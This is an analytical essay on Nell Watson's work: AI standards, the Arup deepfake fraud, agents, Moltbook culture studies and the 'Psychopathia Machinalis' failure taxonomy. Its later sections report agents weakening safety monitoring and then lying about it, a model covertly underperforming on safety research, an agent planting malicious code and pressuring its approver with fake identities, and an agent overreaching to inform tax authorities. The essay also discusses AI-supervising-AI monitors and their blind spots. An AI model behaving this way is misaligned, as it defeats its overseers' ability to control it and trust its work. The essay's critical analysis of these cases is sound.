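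Watson made a stronger point when she warned that systems drift, working well at first and going wrong a month or two later. She said hedge funds' trading systems "went haywire" when the pandemic arrived because nothing in their past data resembled it. In such cases the world changes without any update to the software, so a test at the next update may come too late. She also said someone has to keep monitoring the results, which is the better safeguard here.

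### From principles to standards

Watson told Krohn on the Super Data Science Podcast that the world had some 200 sets of AI ethics principles by 2023. She valued principles because they last, and cited Robert Peel's nearly 200-year-old idea that the police need the public's consent. But a principle does not set out what an engineer should build. For that she looked to standards, which are agreed written specifications, and to certifications, which are findings that a product or organisation meets set criteria.

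Watson explained that anyone can propose an IEEE standard in a document of four or five pages. If the IEEE accepts the proposal, a working group drafts the standard under rules that stop any one party from dominating, and reviewers then comment and vote. Governments sometimes require suppliers to comply with the finished standard, which makes it what she called "soft law".

*IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft transparency standard that Watson worked on, describes a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, with a separate score for each of five groups of people. The score for users depends largely on the documentation, while the score for accident investigators depends on whether they can reconstruct what happened. A care robot with a clear manual but no record of its own actions might therefore score well for users and badly for investigators. Each level above zero is a requirement that an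 assessor can test, though a buyer or regulator still has to decide which level is enough. IEEE (2022) published the final version, IEEE 7001, in March of that year. It has been in force since then and is free to read.

IEEE 3152 was still a project when Watson described it to Krohn. It is meant to let people know whether they are dealing with a human, a machine or a mixture of the two. She gave the example of a household robot that someone is happy to ignore while using the bathroom, until a human operator takes control of it remotely. Another was a salesperson repeating lines an AI supplies through an earpiece.

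IEEE approved the standard in December 2024, with Watson chairing the working group, and it is now active (IEEE, 2024). In *IEEE 3152*, Watson (2025) lists five categories: an unaltered human, an autonomous AI, an AI under human oversight, a human steered by an AI, and media significantly altered by AI. A company can show the category with an icon, a spoken notice or a tag that software can read. She writes that a growing number of organisations are trying out such marks, but names none.

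Watson also writes that the marks help to prevent deepfake scams, in which criminals use AI to imitate a real person. But a criminal can leave the mark off or forge it. The standard would help against fraud only if the marks were hard to forge and honest callers used them so consistently that people became suspicious when one was missing.

### The $25 million video call

On Barefoot's podcast, Watson described thefts of $25 million by "voice phishing". She said a criminal clones the voice of someone who is abroad and calls a colleague, who "pointblank" accepts an instruction to wire money.

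The sum matches a fraud that Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported in early February, a few weeks before the interview. Police said that a finance employee at an unnamed company had joined a video conference with people posing as senior officers, and that the company had lost HK$200 million in 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) covered the case in May, when the company turned out to be the engineering firm Arup. The employee had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. In a CNN report that KEYT carried, an Arup spokesperson confirmed that the criminals had used "fake voices and images".

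Cloned voices were therefore part of the fraud, and Watson's general point stands. She understated it by leaving out the video, which showed the employee what looked like several of his colleagues. Her version also implies that he accepted the order without question. A company might wrongly conclude from this that it should train its staff to be more sceptical, although the employee was sceptical and the criminals still deceived him.

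The transfers averaged about $1.7 million each. If Arup had required a second person to confirm every large payment by calling a number already on file, it would have had 15 chances to stop the theft without anyone needing to spot a fake face. Watson put more hope in AI that detects manipulated media, though she expected an arms race like the one over computer viruses. She also warned that detectors lead to false accusations, more often against some groups than others, and said that one plagiarism checker had flagged the Gettysburg Address as written by a chatbot.

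### Advice to companies

Watson's first advice to organisations was to put their data in order by digitising paper records, checking them for errors and storing them where staff can use them. She then advised them to decide how much risk they can accept, since an entertainment company can experiment more freely than one that runs pipelines or nuclear reactors. She said financial firms should prefer established methods so that they can explain their decisions to regulators and customers.

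She also argued that certification gives companies a commercial advantage, saying that one able to show its system was "quantifiably better than the competitor" would have "a huge asset". She told Krohn that a brand is essentially trust, and that public alarm would eventually bring rules harsh enough to destroy some business models overnight, while companies that already met good standards would cope. On Multiverses' *AI Moonshot*, a mid-2024 podcast with a machine-made transcript, she explained how scoring could work. Experts identify what promotes or hinders a quality such as transparency, set criteria for each factor, and rate companies from one to five, which gives the companies something to compete on.

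Watson had spent about ten years developing standards and certifications, so she had an interest in the demand for them. There is some sign of that demand, such as Anthropic's announcement in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But that certificate covers how a company runs its AI work and does not rank products, and the announcement does not show that it won Anthropic any customers. Watson's 2025 article on IEEE 3152 gives no figures for sales or customer trust.

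Any advantage may also be temporary. If a certificate costs £50,000 and each new customer brings in £100 of profit, the company needs 500 extra customers to break even. Once its rivals have the same certificate, customers have no reason to switch, and every company still bears the cost. If governments made certification compulsory, as Watson told Krohn they probably would, the public might be safer, but every company would bear the cost and none would gain an advantage.

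In 2023 she called the slow uptake of standards "an adoption issue" and said that companies either did not know about them or were preoccupied with the AI race. More companies would have sought certification if it had clearly helped them win that race.

### Who can afford it

Barefoot asked whether everyone would be able to afford a good AI agent. Watson expected AI to make people and nations more equal. She said rival companies' systems were about equally good and prices were falling fast. Open models, which anyone can download, sometimes caught up with the best private ones in less than a year. Slightly simplified versions, perhaps 95% as good, could run free on a laptop or phone. She thought people who struggle with things like tax forms or an unfamiliar city's buses would benefit most.

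Her forecast about open models soon proved right. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason through problems, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model of similar ability. But the full R1 was far too big for a laptop, and the small versions that fit were noticeably weaker. The best service also became more expensive in December 2024, when OpenAI added a $200-a-month plan while keeping its free one. A free model is good enough for most tax forms, but in a dispute with a customer, a bank may be using a much better model than the customer is.

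Availability has not led to equal use either. In Anthropic's figures from September 2025, people in Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's share of the world's working-age population, and people in India only about a quarter as much as expected. The figures cover only Claude, and Indians may prefer other products, but the gap is large.

Even equal use of AI would not guarantee more equal incomes, and Watson gave one reason on Multiverses. She wondered whether companies run by AI might become "a new 1%", controlling so much of the economy that human businesses survived mainly in niches such as craft brewing and baking. Even if a baker uses a free chatbot to do the accounts, an automated competitor with no wages to pay can still charge less for bread.

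## Late 2024 to 2026: AI agents and the comparison with mental illness

By 2023, Watson was predicting that AI agents would follow chatbots. She told Krohn on the Super Data Science Podcast that scaffolding could bring out "latent agency" in existing models. She mentioned ChatDev and MetaGPT, programs that set up a mock company of AI workers, with departments for design, testing and marketing under a single boss. A few months later, on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, she called agents the "imminent next wave" in AI. She said that an agent given a broad mission could delegate parts of it to copies of itself.

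She was right, and by 2026 companies used agents widely, especially to write software. But scaffolding was only part of the reason. AutoGPT had plenty of scaffolding in 2023 and still tended to get stuck repeating the same steps. Agents became dependable on long jobs only after AI companies had also trained the underlying models to reason and use tools. Watson was still stressing scaffolding in December 2024, when she recorded a podcast in Belfast for the AI governance company Enzai. The episode notes, *Agentic AI and our AI Future* (Shankar, 2025), also list as topics how companies should instil morals in their models and what happens when everybody has an assistant that knows them intimately.

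Her best explanation of why agents are harder to control than chatbots is the picnic example she gave Barefoot. An agent asked to organise a picnic should not order a nine-course meal, or give each guest only a wafer and a shot glass of tap water. If the picnic is for a mosque or a synagogue, it should not order ham sandwiches either.

Suppose there are 20 guests and £200 to spend. An agent told to feed everyone as cheaply as possible will buy 20 wafers at 5p each and report that it has saved £199. An agent told to please the guests as much as possible will spend the whole £200 and ask for more. The organiser can rule out both by setting a range of £5 to £10 a head, but the agent could still buy ham sandwiches, which some guests may not eat. To avoid that, it has to know who is coming and what they eat.

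Language models already have the information that observant Muslims and Jews avoid pork. It is harder for an agent to detect that nobody has mentioned who the guests are, and to ask before paying. If a chatbot suggests ham, it does little harm because the organiser can ignore the suggestion, but an agent may already have placed the order. Watson said this was why AI safety, which had been "largely theoretical" until recently, was entering daily life.

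### A culture of their own

Watson also told Krohn that AI characters were already forming communities. They got up, met each other and held "little parties for Valentine's Day", which she compared to "the dawn of an AI civilization". She expected these civilizations to develop their own tastes. She said human culture had become formulaic and that AI might shake it up and start a creative renaissance.

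Krohn took her to mean Character.AI, and she went along with that, but the details match an experiment from earlier the same year. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 AI characters in a simulated town resembling the computer game The Sims. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party at the café. Over two simulated days the news reached 12 others, and five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The number of acquainted pairs also rose from about 50 to about 222, out of a possible 300.

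Watson's complaint that such agents are "too polite to each other" also matches what Park and colleagues found. Their characters were overly cooperative, and one habitually greeted her husband formally and asked polite questions about his day.

The agents held a Valentine's Day party, but the researchers supplied the idea, and the language model had learned from human writing what people do on that day. The experiment is evidence that agents can spread a custom among themselves, but not that they can invent one.

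Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, was a much larger test. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun a private language. These activities closely resembled Watson's civilization, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cast doubt on the resemblance by examining who had started them.

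The software behind most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so posts at irregular times suggest that a person was telling the agent to write. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give a score of 1.44. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

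Irregular timing suggests that a person prompted the agent, but the person may only have told it to post something, and the agent may have come up with the crustaceans by itself. Even so, the viral posts are not good evidence of a culture that agents developed alone.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents on Moltbook influence each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents ignored feedback, hardly adapted to those they talked to, and had no shared memory or lasting leaders. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents over the site's first month and concluded that they responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. Both could be right, since an agent can pick up a forum's habits while still writing about the topics its owner chose. *Collective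 Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reported that activity on the site over eight months had many of the same statistical regularities as activity in human communities. This is weak evidence of a culture, because crowds can produce regular patterns without sharing ideas.

The study most directly relevant to Watson's renaissance is *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months of Moltbook and measured how similar they were in meaning. The writing of each of some 30,000 regularly active agents became narrower over the weeks. It also became slightly more like other agents' writing and modestly less like what people wrote on Reddit. This is a distinct culture, as Watson predicted, but only in a limited sense, and it was becoming more monotonous.

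Some agents stayed original. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that the owners of the more original agents tended to care about novelty, feed their agents unusual material and change that material when the output became repetitive. The researchers chose agents that were already original, so they cannot be sure that the owners made the difference. If the owners did, Watson had the relationship backwards, at least on Moltbook, because people there were keeping the agents from becoming formulaic.

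### Thirty-two disorders

In August 2025 Watson and Ali Hessami, of City University in London, published *Psychopathia Machinalis*, a catalogue of AI failures modelled on psychiatric manuals. It describes 32 "dysfunctions" in seven groups, from failures of knowledge to failures of values. Most have both an English and a mock-Latin name. Hallucination, in which an AI makes things up, is called synthetic confabulation, or *Confabulatio Simulata*.

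The authors began with failures that researchers had already named, such as hallucination and reward hacking. They then looked for recurring patterns in public reports of odd AI behaviour, drawn from company documents, papers, blogs and journalism, and arranged the patterns by analogy with human disorders. A pattern had to be persistent, significantly harm the system's function or alignment, and have a plausible cause of its own in how AI works. Isolated errors and simple bugs were not supposed to count.

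The scheme is most useful for parasitic hyperempathy, in which a chatbot puts the user's comfort ahead of the truth. It might praise a bad business plan, for example, because the user is clearly proud of it. Watson and Hessami attribute the disorder to training that rewards niceness too heavily, and recommend rebalancing the rewards. An engineer could test this explanation by training two versions of a chatbot with different rewards and counting how often each endorses a bad plan.

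Cross-session context shunting, in which one user's data turns up in another's session, is a poor fit. The paper's example is a day in March 2023 when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. The fault was in the software that stored the data, not in the language model. The paper's own table lists the cause as an "implementation bug", which the paper's definition should have excluded.

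The most alarming entry is übermenschal ascendancy, in which an AI invents new values and rejects human constraints as obsolete. Elsewhere, the paper reserves this condition for hypothetical systems far beyond today's, but here it gives a real example, an AutoGPT agent that was researching taxes and decided to report its findings to the tax authorities. The agent overstepped its job, but reporting people to the tax authorities does not amount to rejecting human values.

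The authors call these matches interpretive. Still, Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the example for eight of the 32 disorders, mostly from its first weeks in public in February 2023. Several of the eight could be symptoms of one problem rather than separate disorders, such as training or instructions that made the chatbot unstable in long conversations.

### Therapy, and a test with twelve raters

Watson and Hessami propose treating models with "therapeutic alignment", which adapts methods from human psychotherapy. In their version of cognitive behavioural therapy, software finds contradictions in a model's written reasoning, and engineers then train the model on corrected versions. Their version of narrative therapy corrects false statements a model makes about its own past, such as the claim by Meta's BlenderBot 3 that it grew up in Ohio. For a model that resists correction, they suggest motivational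 interviewing, which uses questions to point out the gap between the model's stated values and its behaviour.

Nobody had tested these treatments as a programme, which the paper lists as future work. Some of the ingredients, including fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), already existed under plainer names. Anthropic later found that examples worked better when they included the AI's ethical reasoning, which gives some support to the idea of getting a model to absorb its values. A risk of the treatment modelled on cognitive therapy is that a model rewarded for reasoning that reads well may learn to write better reasoning without changing its behaviour.

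The paper reports a small test of the categories. Twelve people, mostly not experts, read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose one of three disorders for each. On average, they picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Two of the experts agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The 83.8% is less impressive than it looks. If all twelve had guessed at random, they would still have matched the most popular answer about 48% of the time, because their own guesses decide which answer is most popular. Some descriptions also gave the answer away. One ended with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the choices was a disorder defined as "Lies about its own reasoning process". The twelve also chose from only three options, which is much easier than choosing from 32, as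 an engineer with a misbehaving system would have to. Even perfect agreement on a label would not show that the paper was right about the cause or cure.

Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* describes the paper's aims fairly and calls the work partly speculative. But the headline is misleading, because many of the 32 disorders involve behavior that most people would not call going rogue, such as curt replies or excessive caution. The paper rates ten of them as low risk to the wider system and only two as critical. The article also does not mention the test with twelve raters or that the therapies were untried.

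The Live Science article also makes a smaller error. It describes hallucination as "a result of a condition called synthetic confabulation", but in the paper synthetic confabulation is another name for hallucination. The error points to a problem with the whole approach, because medical language makes this mistake easy when people expect a diagnosis to explain their symptoms.

### Faulty products as patients

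A more serious objection is that this kind of language helps companies avoid blame. In *Going rogue*, published in Fortune in August, Ahmed (2026) complained that AI models are now said to "escape" and "hallucinate", while other products are said to malfunction. He argued that if the public thinks of these systems as autonomous, the people who built them look less responsible. He was writing about how AI failures are described in general, not about Watson's paper. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar point about a case involving Anthropic, saying that the agents had done "exactly what human beings told them to do".

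Watson and Hessami anticipated part of this. They call their framework "analogical, not literal" and write that, as far as anyone can tell, machines do not suffer from mental illness. They chose psychiatry because psychiatrists have long classified persistent, complicated behaviour whose causes are hard to see, and because they wanted a vocabulary that engineers and policymakers could share.

That answers the charge that they think machines have minds, but it does not deal with responsibility. Usually nobody is to blame for a person's depression, whereas a chatbot that flatters its users has a manufacturer that chose how to train it. The paper handles this better than its vocabulary suggests, since many entries trace the disorder to a training decision. A regulator who reads that "the company rewarded niceness too heavily" knows whom to question, but one who reads that "the chatbot has parasitic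 hyperempathy" does not. People are also more likely to repeat a short phrase like that than a table of causes.

Seth's alternative can also be too simple. Ahmed describes an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute found, during testing, trying to slip malicious code into a public software project and inventing online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. The institute says nobody had specifically prompted the deception. The people who built and ran the agent remain responsible for it, but they need terms to describe behaviour that nobody requested.

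### Drift, not rebellion

The Hindustan Times published an interview with Watson, *Earlier machines replaced labour; AI replaces thought*, on 26 October 2025. Gowri S (2025) began by asking what people should worry about. "The danger isn't defiance, but untethered competence," Watson replied. She said that loss of control would take the form of drift, with systems "pursuing our goals too efficiently, in unanticipated, unapproved ways". They would try to achieve what people asked for regardless of the method.

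With Barefoot, Watson had used "drift" for systems that get worse over time. Here she uses it for overreach, which an agent can do on its first day. She made the same argument in the 2014 talk with a more extreme example, a machine that ends humanity out of compassion rather than an agent that orders a nine-course picnic. Her argument here is also in tension with the paper she had published eleven weeks earlier, because an AI that discards human constraints as obsolete is rebelling by any normal use of the word.

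Two disclosures by OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 allow a rough test of Watson's claim. In October, ABC News reported that the company had described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation. On that reading, the case fits Watson's claim closely, because the agents had a legitimate job and removed an obstacle without permission. One of them then falsely denied what it had done, which is harder to explain as efficiency. The agent in the British case also used deception, but it did so to further its task.

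The second disclosure, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), counts against Watson's view. OpenAI reported in November that one of its models did worse work, without telling anyone, when a task was presented as safety research. The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work, although the company did not find the exact cause. A system that drifts in Watson's sense pursues its goal too hard, but this one held back. It did not openly defy anyone either, so its behavior fits neither drift nor rebellion.

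Her own taxonomy includes a closer match, covert capability concealment, in which a system hides how much it can do. This describes the behaviour fairly well, but Watson and Hessami attribute the disorder to fear of repercussions after training that punishes new abilities, whereas OpenAI's evidence pointed to ethical doubts. An engineer who accepted the diagnosis might therefore try to fix the wrong cause.

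### Safer Agentic AI

Watson and Hessami turned to prevention in their book *Safer Agentic AI*. Watson also chairs an IEEE group of experts on the same subject. The episode notes for Futurise's *Building Safer Agentic AI*, a podcast with Rob Price, list three principles: alignment, "epistemic hygiene" and "bounded goals". The last two mean, roughly, keeping an agent's beliefs in line with the evidence and limiting what it may do to complete a task. In April 2026, Watson discussed the book again on The AI Forecast's *Agentic AI Is Forcing a Governance Reset*. According to the episode notes, she called AI "the butler for the brain". The notes also recommend tracking where data comes from, planning for risks before they materialise, and "AI supervising AI".

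Bounded goals work well against the failures that Watson calls drift. An agent that can spend at most £200 cannot order a banquet, and one without access to the monitoring software cannot switch it off. These limits have to be built into the systems around the agent, because an agent that treats a routine instruction as permission may also treat a written rule as flexible.

Supervision by another AI is appealing because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, but it works better if the supervisor makes different mistakes from the agents. Suppose agents take a million actions and 1,000 of them are harmful. A supervisor that misses one harmful action in ten lets 100 through. If the supervisor is a copy of the agents' model and misreads the instructions in the same way, it could let through nearly all 1,000.

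Neither safeguard deals easily with an agent that quietly does less than it can. Such an agent stays within its limits, and a supervisor that sees only mediocre work may conclude that the task was hard. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour that the company disclosed in November. Its staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked, and the company measured the gap in performance by giving the model matched tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable.
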